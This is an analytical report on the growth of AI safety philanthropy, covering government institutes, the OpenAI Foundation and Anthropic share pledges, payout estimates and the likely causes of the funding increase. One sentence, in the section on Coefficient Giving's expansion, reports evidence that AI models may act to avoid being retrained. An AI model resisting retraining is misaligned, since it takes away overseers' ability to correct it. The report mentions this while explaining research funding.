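Government spending also supports work that donors fund. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free software platform for testing AI models, which DSIT calls an international reference point for evaluations. A small nonprofit that uses Inspect can spend its grant on designing a new test instead of writing the software to run one. This saves donors some money, though neither the government nor the donors record it as funding.

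The institutes also make certain grants more useful. Before 2023, somebody who designed a test for dangerous biological knowledge had to hope that an AI company would run it. Now a public body with access to unreleased models can run the test and tell ministers the result. Training grants benefit too, because a course in AI policy is more likely to lead to a government job when governments have teams working on the subject. This probably gave donors a reason to spend more on both tests and training, but the timing alone is weak evidence, because ChatGPT had raised interest in AI among both donors and ministers.

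Some people now have links to both government and nonprofits. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes an interviewee, Wallich, whose disclaimer mentions both the AI Security Institute and the Constellation Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California. Wallich thinks that "both the field and government capacity" need to grow faster. Donors can help the field directly, but they can usually help build government capacity only by supplying people, research or money for a joint fund.

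### Do the institutes struggle to keep staff?

Berger told Smith that the institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". The evidence for this is much stronger in the United States than in Britain. The American centre lost two directors in four months, and the Associated Press reports other departures but doesn't say how many. Politics explains at least one director's exit better than pay does, since the government fired him almost immediately. Higher salaries at AI companies may still make the centre's other jobs harder to fill.

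Congress could make recruitment harder as well. Obernolte's bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. He proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too, saying the right number was not yet clear. If the limit stays, it could prevent the centre from hiring willing applicants even if its funding grows.

The British institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, but headcount does not show how many leave each year or where they go. An organisation that hires 60 people in a year and loses 30 of them still grows. Leung's promotion shows that the institute has kept at least one of its most prominent experts for several years.

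It has lost at least one as well. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, which has a Coefficient grant of about twice the institute's annual research budget. Berger's foundation is therefore part of the competition for staff that he describes. Irving may do more good at Resolution, where he has more money and does not need a minister's approval, and his research may still help the British government. But a donor who offers a government's leading scientist far more money than the government can spend should not treat that government's trouble keeping staff simply as a gap for philanthropy to fill.

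Berger also said government would not move as fast as philanthropy. That was not true of Britain in 2023, when ministers promised the £100 million in April and had an institute by November. It better fits the United States, where the centre's yearly budget is still $10 million three years after the Biden administration announced it.

The case for philanthropy is stronger in publishing results than in replacing government staff. When the American centre stopped releasing its reports, the public lost a source of information on how safely AI systems perform, and hiring more people there would not have brought the reports back. A donor-funded evaluator such as METR can publish without the White House's permission, but it needs access to the models and usually depends on the companies that make them to provide it.

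## How much will the fortunes made by AI companies add?

The fortunes made at OpenAI and Anthropic could double AI safety funding within a few years, or they could add very little. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the shares that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised to public causes are together worth roughly $500 billion. But these donors have not decided how much will go to AI safety, and much of the wealth is in shares they cannot yet sell or have no duty to spend.

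### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its founding nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept 26 per cent of the company. eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) puts the stake's value at the time at about $130 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, puts it at about $220 billion by May 2026, based on an $850 billion valuation of OpenAI.

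The foundation has pledged at least $1 billion over a year, which is less than half a per cent of the $220 billion. The pledge also covers medical research and the economic effects of AI, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, but when it made its first grants in December 2025, it had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

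AI resilience is the programme that matters for AI safety. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained the idea by comparing AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and building codes. OpenAI's early team had thought that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, called alignment only one part of the problem and described four areas of work:

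| Area | Planned work | AI safety in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| AI model safety | Independent evaluation of models, public systems for checking them in use, alignment research | Yes |
| Biosecurity | Detecting outbreaks early, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical countermeasures | Partly, since it also protects against natural epidemics |
| Cybersecurity | Defences for important organisations with little money, preparation for attacks by more advanced AI | Partly |
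| Young people | Research on how AI affects learning, relationships and development | No |

The OpenAI Foundation did not say how it would divide the more than $130 million in grants it was finalising in June 2026 among these areas. If each got an equal share, model safety would receive about $33 million, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants came to in 2024. With the same equal split, model safety would get only about $63 million of the $250 million that Manifund expects from the programme this year. Model safety could easily get a larger share. In September the foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board.

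US law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger said he suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation. Five per cent of $220 billion would be $11 billion a year, about eleven times the present budget. Reich pointed out that the foundation could legally keep its $1 billion promise by putting much of the money into a donor-advised fund, where it might stay for years. Berger doubted that the foundation would do this.

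### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Anthropic expects roughly a fifth of its shares to go to the public good, which would be worth about $300 billion at that price. That fifth consists of the founders' pledge, the shares that staff pledge and the company matches, and a new Public Benefit Fund, according to a company description quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

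| Source | Share of Anthropic | Value at listing | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | about 7.5% | $112 billion | Apparently no legal duty to give, and no deadline |
| Staff pledges and company match | about 7.5% | about $110 billion | Charitable once donated, but often no deadline for grants |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $75 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and decides how it gives |

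The staff figure is the 20 per cent minus the other two figures. If "roughly 20 per cent" means anything from 18 to 22, the staff's part could be worth about $80 billion to $140 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders promised to donate 80 per cent of their shares when they started the company. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion. It appears to rest on their word alone, so a founder could wait for decades or give less than promised. Many rich people have made a similar promise since 2010 by signing the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to give away most of their wealth, and its record is a reason for caution. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, call the results underwhelming. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, also cites the Giving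 Pledge as a reason to doubt large forecasts of AI giving.

The founders' pledge does not name a cause either. The US treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

Anthropic's staff programme is unusually generous. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early employees who donated shares received a 3:1 match, so a gift worth $1 million brought charities $4 million. Anthropic offered that ratio only to early hires. A 1:1 match would turn the same gift into $2 million, so the terms for later staff could make a large difference to the total. The company makes its matching gifts in a separate class of shares, Class N. About half of its employees take part, and it had 5,300 when it listed.

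### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund a month before the listing, subject to stockholder approval. Beyond the initial 5 per cent, the board may add 2 per cent of the company's shares for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, for example, a rise to $2.25 trillion would let the board increase the fund's stake to 7 per cent, worth about $158 billion.

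The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP that this leaves decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work and not to use its shares for lobbying or political gifts.

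AI safety may get little from this $75 billion fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial as well as public value. It suggests that the fund might make large gifts to charities or pay particular groups directly, and its main example is workers harmed by AI's effects on jobs. An outside safety organisation could still qualify for a gift, but the announcement doesn't reserve any money for one.

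### What became of the early Anthropic stakes?

Several early investors in Anthropic were already paying for AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn and Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, took part in the first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX provided most of a $580 million round.

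Philanthropy lost FTX's stake in Anthropic when the exchange went bankrupt. Its administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers and other creditors. They received about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid, but sold before most of the rise in Anthropic's value.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson, who did not name the nonprofit, told The New York Times that they did this to avoid profiting personally. The shares are therefore already set aside for charity, though not necessarily for AI safety. They may be partly why Coefficient Giving can expand so quickly.

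Tallinn's investment could matter even if he has kept only a small part of it. At the listing price, 0.1 per cent of Anthropic is worth $1.5 billion, more than 40 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. Holdings like these also give safety donors a financial interest in an AI company.

### Ransohoff's estimate

In May 2026 Ransohoff tried to work out how much all this wealth could add to philanthropy each year. She counted three sources and left out early investors:

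| Source | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | about 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company | about 90 |
| Anthropic's staff | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, adjusted for a higher valuation | about 60 |
| **Sum** | | **about 370** |

She then assumed that the donors would want to spend 10 per cent a year, which gives $37 billion. Her upper figure of about $100 billion assumes that both companies double in value and that donors, worried about the arrival of advanced AI, aim to spend 15 per cent a year. Multiplied out, those assumptions give $111 billion. American charities currently receive about $600 billion a year, so the amounts in her range would add 6–17 per cent to that.

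Ransohoff was estimating what donors would like to spend if they found good enough projects, and she warned that the real amount could be much lower. Her figures for Anthropic are out of date because the company is now worth much more, although a founders' pledge of $112 billion implies that the seven founders own about 9 per cent of it, less than the 13 per cent she assumed. She also wrote before Anthropic announced its fund. Replacing her Anthropic figures with the $300 billion now implied for the company raises total assets to about $520 billion, and 10 per cent of that is $52 billion.

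Most critics dispute the 10 per cent figure. Reich said that even rich people typically give away only 1–1.5 per cent a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes a similar figure, 1.2 per cent of assets, from Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion in donations a year.

The two rates measure different things, however. The 1.2 per cent is a share of everything that very rich people own, most of which they may never have intended for charity. Ransohoff applied her 10 per cent only to money that its owners had set aside or promised to give. She based it on what institutions that already hold charitable money pay out each year, which by her figures averages 5–9 per cent for foundations and 20–25 per cent for donor-advised funds. The 1.2 per cent rate fits the founders better, since they still own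 their shares. It fits the OpenAI Foundation less well, because its stake, about three fifths of Ransohoff's total, already belongs to a nonprofit. Yet the foundation's current budget is less than 1.2 per cent of its assets.

Berger thought 10 per cent was "not a crazy assumption", because these donors may spend faster than earlier ones. He was more worried about relying on the valuations of two volatile companies. Reich, although sceptical, also saw a reason why Ransohoff's estimate might be too low. Someone who expects AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should want to give now, while money can still solve problems. Tallinn reached a similar conclusion about his own fortune around 2017.

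### Why the money may arrive slowly

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Such restrictions are common after a company goes public, because a rush of sales by insiders could push down the share price. A nonprofit that hires in early 2027, hoping for gifts from Anthropic staff, may therefore have to pay its new employees for months before any gifts arrive.

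Even after employees donate, the money may not reach a charity for a long time. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, including Daffy. These accounts suit people who have suddenly become rich and have not yet chosen charities. American donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion. Allardice and Goldberg estimate that the funds pay out about a quarter of their assets each year, but a substantial part of that only moves to other donor-advised funds.

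Reich and Berger disagreed about how serious this is. Reich called the funds "a scandal", partly because the firms that run them earn fees on money that stays in the accounts. He also said that the industry publishes averages instead of figures for each account, so a few active donors could raise the average even if many others give nothing. Berger replied that an average payout of about 20 per cent is far above the 5 per cent typical of private foundations. If Anthropic's staff put all of their $110 billion into such funds, a 20 per cent payout would release $22 billion in the first year, while a 5 per cent payout would release $5.5 billion.

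Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects people who work in AI to give sooner than older donors because they see its effects every day. He may be right, but Daffy would benefit if his prediction persuaded AI workers to open accounts. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects AI donors to feel more urgency, but he told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away their whole fortunes.

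The shares could also lose much of their value before anyone sells them. *What if the third wave is a puddle* argues that a correction in AI companies' valuations is likely and that giving may grow slowly. If Anthropic's valuation halved, the founders' pledge would fall to $56 billion and the Public Benefit Fund to less than $38 billion. OpenAI would probably lose value too, because investors in both companies are betting on the same technology. Pollard cites high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at Nvidia as reasons for doubt.

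The collapse of FTX showed the risk of charities planning around one company's success. Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a real and fast-growing business, and its shares trade on a public market. They are also much easier to sell than Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens were. But nonprofits that make commitments based on the November share price are taking a similar but smaller risk.

### How much would go to AI safety?

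The extra money for AI safety depends on three numbers:

extra funding per year = charitable assets × share paid out each year × share of the payout for AI safety

If 10 per cent of Ransohoff's $370 billion were paid out, that would be $37 billion, and 5 per cent of that for AI safety would be $1.85 billion. The funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give the same amount in total in 2026. Their total already includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, so counting that money only once, the field's total would rise to about $3.5 billion.

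The 5 per cent is only an illustration. No donor has fixed a share for AI safety, and other reasonable guesses give very different results:

| Paid out each year | 1% for AI safety | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $0.04 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.44 billion | $0.89 billion |
| 5% | $0.19 billion | $0.93 billion | $1.85 billion | $3.70 billion |
| 10% | $0.37 billion | $1.85 billion | $3.70 billion | $7.40 billion |
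| 15% | $0.56 billion | $2.78 billion | $5.55 billion | $11.10 billion |

The lowest amount is slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, and the highest is six times what the whole field expects in 2026.

Donors' behaviour so far gives weak and conflicting evidence about the share of their giving that will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's first $130 million for AI resilience was 13 per cent of its $1 billion budget, but if that money were split equally between the programme's four areas, model safety would get about 3 per cent of the budget. Coefficient Giving, whose donors have long thought about AI risk, spent about a third of its 2025 money on AI safety.

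Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, which also supports global health and animal welfare. In 2010, long before he founded the company, Dario Amodei explained his charitable giving on GiveWell's blog and discussed how to weigh an adult's death against an infant's. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has already talked to a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Some staff may also prefer to give to other causes because they already spend their working days on AI safety.

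The payout rate and the AI safety share may be linked, because donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years have more reason to give quickly and to choose AI safety than donors who think the risk is remote. That link would make very high and very low totals more likely than if the two rates were independent. Berger expects "historically large increases" in giving for AI safety and for beneficial uses of AI, but he gave no figure.

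If thousands of employees gave, applicants would also have more people to ask for money. If Coefficient rejects a researcher, ten Anthropic employees might be willing to give $20,000 each. However, those employees' wealth would depend on the same share price, so they would protect applicants from a crash in that price much less than ten unrelated donors would.

### Is the field short of people, or are donors overlooking them?

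Ransohoff thinks the new giving will be limited less by money than by absorptive capacity, the amount a field can spend well given its people and organisations. She calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with a budget of about $10 million. She accepts that American charities as a whole could handle another $50 billion, but doubts whether enough projects will appeal to these donors. She wants more talented people to start organisations that do.

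*The Absorption Problem* claims more broadly that the great majority of charities cannot credibly promise to use much more money well and quickly. There are practical obstacles even to sending cash to poor households, which sounds like one of the easiest ways to spend a large sum. GiveDirectly's recipients need a mobile phone to get the money, so the charity spent part of 2026 building a supply chain that could provide many more phones, at about $15 each.

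Others think donors are ignoring organisations that could use the money now. *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy* (Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz, 2026) points to MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who has given existing nonprofits more than $26 billion since 2019, mostly in large gifts with no conditions. In a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 90 per cent of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances and larger programmes. *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, from the global development think tank CGD, argues that large organisations already working in poor countries could take much of the new money.

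Scott's example is useful but limited. Her gifts average less than $4 billion a year, about a tenth of Ransohoff's lower estimate, and the study relied on recipients' own reports. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz help run a job-training charity that would like more donations. More importantly, a charity that trains nurses can often open another class with familiar methods and teachers. An AI safety group can't grow just by repeating what works, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI much more capable than people is safe.

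The shortage of people is therefore more plausible for AI safety than for charity in general. At $500,000 a year each, including overheads, $1.85 billion would pay for 3,700 additional researchers, about six times the roughly 600 people doing technical AI safety work in 2025. Some of the money could go to computing power instead, which would require fewer new staff, but people would still have to design experiments worth running.

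Donors may be overlooking capable people in AI safety too. The 2015 grant competition rejected most applicants, and in 2026 both the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders and Coefficient's staff were short of time. Some of the rejected proposals were surely weak, but rushed funders cannot be sure which ones. At least part of the problem is a lack of people who can judge the work, and hiring more grantmakers would relieve it faster than training thousands of researchers.

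Reich also suggested giving the money to universities, because they could absorb gifts of $100 million or $1 billion relatively quickly. They already employ many computer scientists who could study AI safety. A gift that large could pay for permanent professorships, so academics would not have to depend on short grants like those of 2015. Clara Collier, *Asterisk*'s editor, was sceptical about Reich's related idea of founding new universities, since student numbers are falling and small experimental colleges are struggling. Her objection applies less to a research institute at an existing university, because the institute would not need to recruit undergraduates.

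Someone still has to choose the recipients. In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, to finish within their lifetimes and to need few staff, but they can usually achieve only two of these aims. He recommends giving through organisations such as Coefficient, which already employ people to find and check projects. Reich and *Asterisk* both have some ties to such organisations, as Reich once sat on GiveWell's board and Coefficient helps to fund *Asterisk*. Berger expects new donors to follow the advice of existing organisations, like his own, well under half of the time.

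He advises donors who have cash today to spend it faster, partly to build organisations that can use the later money. An AI safety group that received its first grant when Anthropic went public would have only about half a year to hire staff and produce some work before most Anthropic employees could begin to give.

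## What caused the growth?

The growth began when a few donors and their advisers became convinced that advanced AI could be dangerous. Rapid progress in AI best explains the much larger increase in 2025 and 2026. Donors needed great wealth to give on this scale, but changes in their wealth are a poor predictor of when they gave more. Public alarm after the release of ChatGPT brought in surprisingly little philanthropic money.

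Funding can grow because more money is available, as when a donor's shares rise in price, or because more projects are worth funding, as when a course produces good researchers. If money grows faster than the number of good projects, funders have to lower their standards or leave money unspent, and if it grows more slowly, they reject proposals they would once have accepted. Progress in AI can increase both the money and the number of good projects, because it worries donors and gives researchers more capable models to study.

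Each proposed cause also predicts when giving should rise and who should give:

| Proposed cause | When giving should rise | Who should give more |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about AI risk | When a donor or adviser accepts them | People who have studied the subject |
| Progress in AI, short timelines | After major advances | Donors who follow AI, including former doubters |
| Donors' wealth | When their assets rise | Existing donors, to all their causes |
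| Public alarm after ChatGPT | From 2023 | People new to the field |
| Company safety teams | From about 2017 | Donors who had thought the subject eccentric |
| Government institutes | From late 2023 | Donors to model testing and policy |
| More fundable projects | As new groups and researchers mature | Most funders, without lower standards |

### 2015–2017: a few people change their minds

Neither AI companies nor governments can have started the growth. Elon Musk made his gift in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority two months later. At the end of 2016, the leading AI companies had no more than seven safety researchers in total, and no government opened a safety institute until 2023. Company researchers did, however, sign the 2015 open letter that impressed both donors.

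Wealth alone doesn't explain the growth either. Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were all rich before they funded AI safety work, and many equally rich people showed no interest in it.

Persuasion fits the timing much better, but the arguments did not always convince the people who controlled the money. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she didn't fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She and Moskovitz funded the work from 2015 because they trusted those colleagues. Alexander Berger also doubted at first that AI safety was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. The field's largest source of money therefore depended on Holden Karnofsky and a handful of staff and advisers. Progress in AI already played a part, since Karnofsky partly credited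 deep learning with changing his mind.

Good projects were scarce at this stage. Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that a lack of talent and clear strategy limited the early grants, so the organisation paid for training and new research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. The programme began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now runs several groups a year of around 100 people. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger chose it as an example of success, and his wife works there, but it still shows how early grants can cause later growth by training people who go on to need grants of their own.

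### 2022–2024: attention rises while fortunes fall

Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell sharply in 2022, and Moskovitz lost much of his fortune. Open Philanthropy reported in July that its available assets had fallen by about 40 per cent, and by the end of the year they had lost almost half their value. Its grants across all causes still rose, which suggests that wealth did not set the pace of giving. They went from roughly $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

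The loss did affect global health. Open Philanthropy had planned to give $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell but gave $350 million. Such charities can often use a great deal of money at a similar value per dollar, so slightly raising the minimum value per dollar required for funding excludes many grants at once. In research, the value of each additional dollar can fall much faster. In Open Philanthropy's illustration, the first $10 million for a research group does 2,000 times as much good per dollar as a benchmark gift, but the next $10 million does only 500 times as much as the benchmark because there are too few specialists to hire. The group would therefore get only the first $10 million whether the minimum was 1,000 or 1,500 times the benchmark.

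Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments to work on catastrophic risks in November 2022, after FTX collapsed, while it decided how much to raise its standard for grants. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reports that staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months and found that only 40–70 per cent of the money would have met the new standard. He still expected total spending to stay flat or rise, because there were now so many more good projects without funding.

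Open Philanthropy also had money to spare. Karnofsky calculated that it would have to roughly double its spending on these risks to use up the available capital within 20 years. It raised its standard for grants partly to save money for projects that did not exist yet.

FTX's collapse reduced the money in the field but gave Open Philanthropy a stronger reason to give. Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. By default, it assumes that the value of an extra dollar varies inversely with a field's total funding. If expected funding falls from $100 million to $40 million a year, for example, the next dollar does 2.5 times as much good. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy said it aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants.

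The increase took time because the organisation was short of staff. Its grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. In 2023 it concentrated on hiring, and its giving in this area did not increase much. Berger later called its 2024 spending on technical safety too slow, and blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants.

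ChatGPT came out in the same month FTX failed, so their effects are hard to separate. If public alarm had driven donations, many new donors should have arrived in 2023. But Open Philanthropy still saw little philanthropic money from others in early 2024, despite the surge of interest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which anyone could give to, was short of money within a year of ChatGPT's release. It closed in 2026 with about $3.7 million left, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The FTX scandal may have put off some potential donors.

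Governments responded to ChatGPT much faster than philanthropists did, but their new institutes don't explain the later growth in giving well. Although Open Philanthropy cited the institutes as a sign that progress on AI risk was possible, its giving barely rose in the year the first ones opened. It doubled in 2025, after a year in which, according to Berger, politicians had become somewhat less interested in AI safety. California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, and France was preparing a summit that would sideline the subject.

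### What Tallinn's giving shows about wealth

Tallinn's donations offer another test. In 2020 he pledged to give, in each of five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's cryptocurrency. The minimum therefore rose and fell with an asset he cared about. He reported the results in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* and its successors for 2022, 2023 and 2024:

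| Year | Minimum ($ million) | Change | Given ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14.4 | – | 22 | – |
| 2022 | 19.9 | +38% | 23 | +5% |
| 2023 | 23.8 | +20% | 44 | +91% |
| 2024 | 42.0 | +76% | 51 | +16% |

Tallinn's giving nearly doubled in the year when the minimum price rose least. That counts against a simple link between wealth and giving, although the lowest price in a year is a crude measure of his wealth, and he has other investments. The timing fits both the excitement over ChatGPT and the funding gap that FTX left, and one donor's record can't show which mattered more.

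Tallinn's comments show that a shortage of projects had given way to a shortage of money. In his overview for 2021, he thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process could not handle all the money he might owe if ether kept its price. Three years later, he wrote that the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested" and encouraged applicants to look for other donors too.

### 2025–2026: why did Coefficient Giving expand so fast?

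Emily Oehlsen, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity, has given two main reasons for the expansion. Many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they previously thought, possibly within a few years. According to Coefficient, her own forecast also moved, largely because of new AI capabilities, coding agents, AI companies' unprecedented revenue growth and her daily use of AI.

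The other reason is that AI may bring new wealth to philanthropy, and Oehlsen wants organisations to be ready to use it well. They need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. The Transformative AI Fund gives a similar reason for its small grants.

Short timelines can raise giving a great deal even if a donor gets no richer. If a donor wants to spend a fortune in equal yearly amounts, the share to give each year is:

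yearly share of the starting fortune = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return on investments after inflation and n is the number of years. Karnofsky used a return of 5 per cent in 2023 and considered periods of 20 and 50 years. The same formula also works for shorter periods:

| Years to spend the fortune | Share given each year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 13.0% |
| 5 | 23.1% |

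A donor who moved from a 20-year plan to a 5-year plan would give nearly three times as much each year, so a changed forecast of when transformative AI will arrive could by itself explain a very large increase. However, Coefficient has not announced a 5-year plan, and a donor might sensibly keep some money for problems that appear after transformative AI arrives.

Coefficient published these reasons while it was advertising for staff and founders, so it had an interest in making the work sound urgent. Its earlier statements make the account more credible. In March 2025, before most of the growth, Berger called it a central, open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. A year later he admitted that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much more accurately than he had. He had half expected progress to slow each year, and it hadn't. He also noted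 that extrapolating from recent trends can drive bubbles.

Tuna similarly says that no single argument changed her mind, but that the evidence of AI progress accumulated and she trusted the colleagues who knew it best. Her account adds less evidence than an independent donor's would, because she chairs Coefficient and listened to the same people.

The stated reasons explain why Coefficient wanted to give more, but they don't explain as well why giving jumped in 2026. In his letter that March, Berger had already discussed short timelines and the coming wave of donors, yet he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations. By September, Coefficient was on course to nearly triple its AI giving. In between, staff had shortened the approval process and encouraged existing grantees to submit much larger plans,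 which probably explains much of the timing. The Hugging Face breach in July came too late to cause the growth of 2025, though it may have contributed to some of that summer's grants.

### Was the increase specific to AI?

Coefficient increased its giving across all its causes. It gave a little over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 per cent from the year before, so the 2024 total was about $650 million. It is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith.

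| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected | Growth, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 168 | 351 | 1,000 | 6.0 times |
| Everything else | about 480 | about 650 | about 1,000 | 2.1 times |

A cause that affected all of Coefficient's giving equally, such as richer donors, would have roughly doubled its AI safety funding. That funding grew sixfold, so something more specific to AI must account for the remaining factor of nearly three. AI also influenced some of Coefficient's other giving, including biosecurity, where grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first eight or nine months of 2026.

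Part of the AI-specific growth came from better projects. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger explains that more capable models had made experiments more useful. Researchers had long predicted, for instance, that an AI might act to avoid being retrained. By early 2025 they had some evidence of this in real models and could start testing remedies. A shortage of promising research directions had held the field back, and now it mainly lacked money and people.

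Donors' wealth still mattered. Moskovitz and Tuna had long planned to give away nearly everything within their lifetimes, and their giving was approaching the rate this requires. Their Anthropic shares may also have helped. The OpenAI Foundation is a clearer case, since it could become a large funder only because of its stake in OpenAI. Its expected $250 million makes up about a fifth of the increase in Manifund's totals between 2025 and 2026.

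Tallinn's giving has not jumped similarly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million of his money in 2026, compared with roughly $35 million in 2025. The fund's main round exceeded that range only because Moskovitz added $29 million. Tallinn had already sped up his giving around 2017 because of AI, so he had less reason to change his plans in response to recent progress. He may also have less money to spare than Moskovitz and Tuna.

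### Too few donors for statistics

A statistical study of these causes would have only 12 yearly totals to use, from 2015 to 2026, and some of those are forecasts. A simple model with seven causes would have to estimate eight numbers, including the starting level, which is only four fewer than the number of totals. Most of the causes also grew over the same years, so their effects would be very hard to separate. Because one organisation provides more than half the money, many of the totals mainly reflect decisions by the same few people.

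Studying that organisation alone doesn't solve the problem. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* compared its grants up to late 2022 with estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and found little correlation. But by Moskovitz's own account, the estimates left out about $3 billion already in foundations. A donor who gives away a few per cent of their wealth a year can also keep giving at the same rate for some time after a large fall in share prices. The lack of correlation therefore shows that giving did not follow the stock market from year to year, but not that Moskovitz and Tuna could have given as much with a much smaller fortune.

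Coefficient provided more than two-thirds of the field's funding in 2025. Without it, other donors might have made up some of the difference, though they replaced only part of what FTX had promised. Berger told Smith that organisations such as Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a nonprofit that receives such large grants. Without Redwood, some of its researchers might have done similar work at an AI company.

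It is much harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT. AI would have kept improving, and another product might have caught the public's attention a few months later.

### Ranking the causes

From the strongest evidence to the weakest:

1. **Arguments that persuaded a few donors and advisers.** They acted before most other causes existed and explained their reasons at the time. This accounts for the start of the growth, when the sums were small.
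2. **Progress in AI and shorter timelines.** Coefficient's AI safety funding grew almost three times as much as its other giving, and its leaders had discussed their changing forecasts before the largest increase. The evidence comes mostly from one organisation, but that organisation supplied nearly half of the expected increase in 2026.
3. **More projects worth funding.** Open Philanthropy raised its standard in 2023 and still expected to spend as much or more. Donors had paid to create many of these projects, so they are partly a result of earlier growth.
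4. **Donors' wealth.** Nobody could have given these sums without it, and it explains the OpenAI Foundation's arrival. But Open Philanthropy gave more in 2022 while its assets fell by almost half.
5. **Public alarm after ChatGPT.** It moved governments quickly, but few large new donors followed.
6. **Company safety teams.** They gave trainees somewhere to work and probably made the subject more respectable. AI was improving at the same time, and no major donor has named the teams as a main reason for giving more.
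7. **Government institutes.** They opened eight years after the early gifts, and the largest funder's giving hardly changed when they did.

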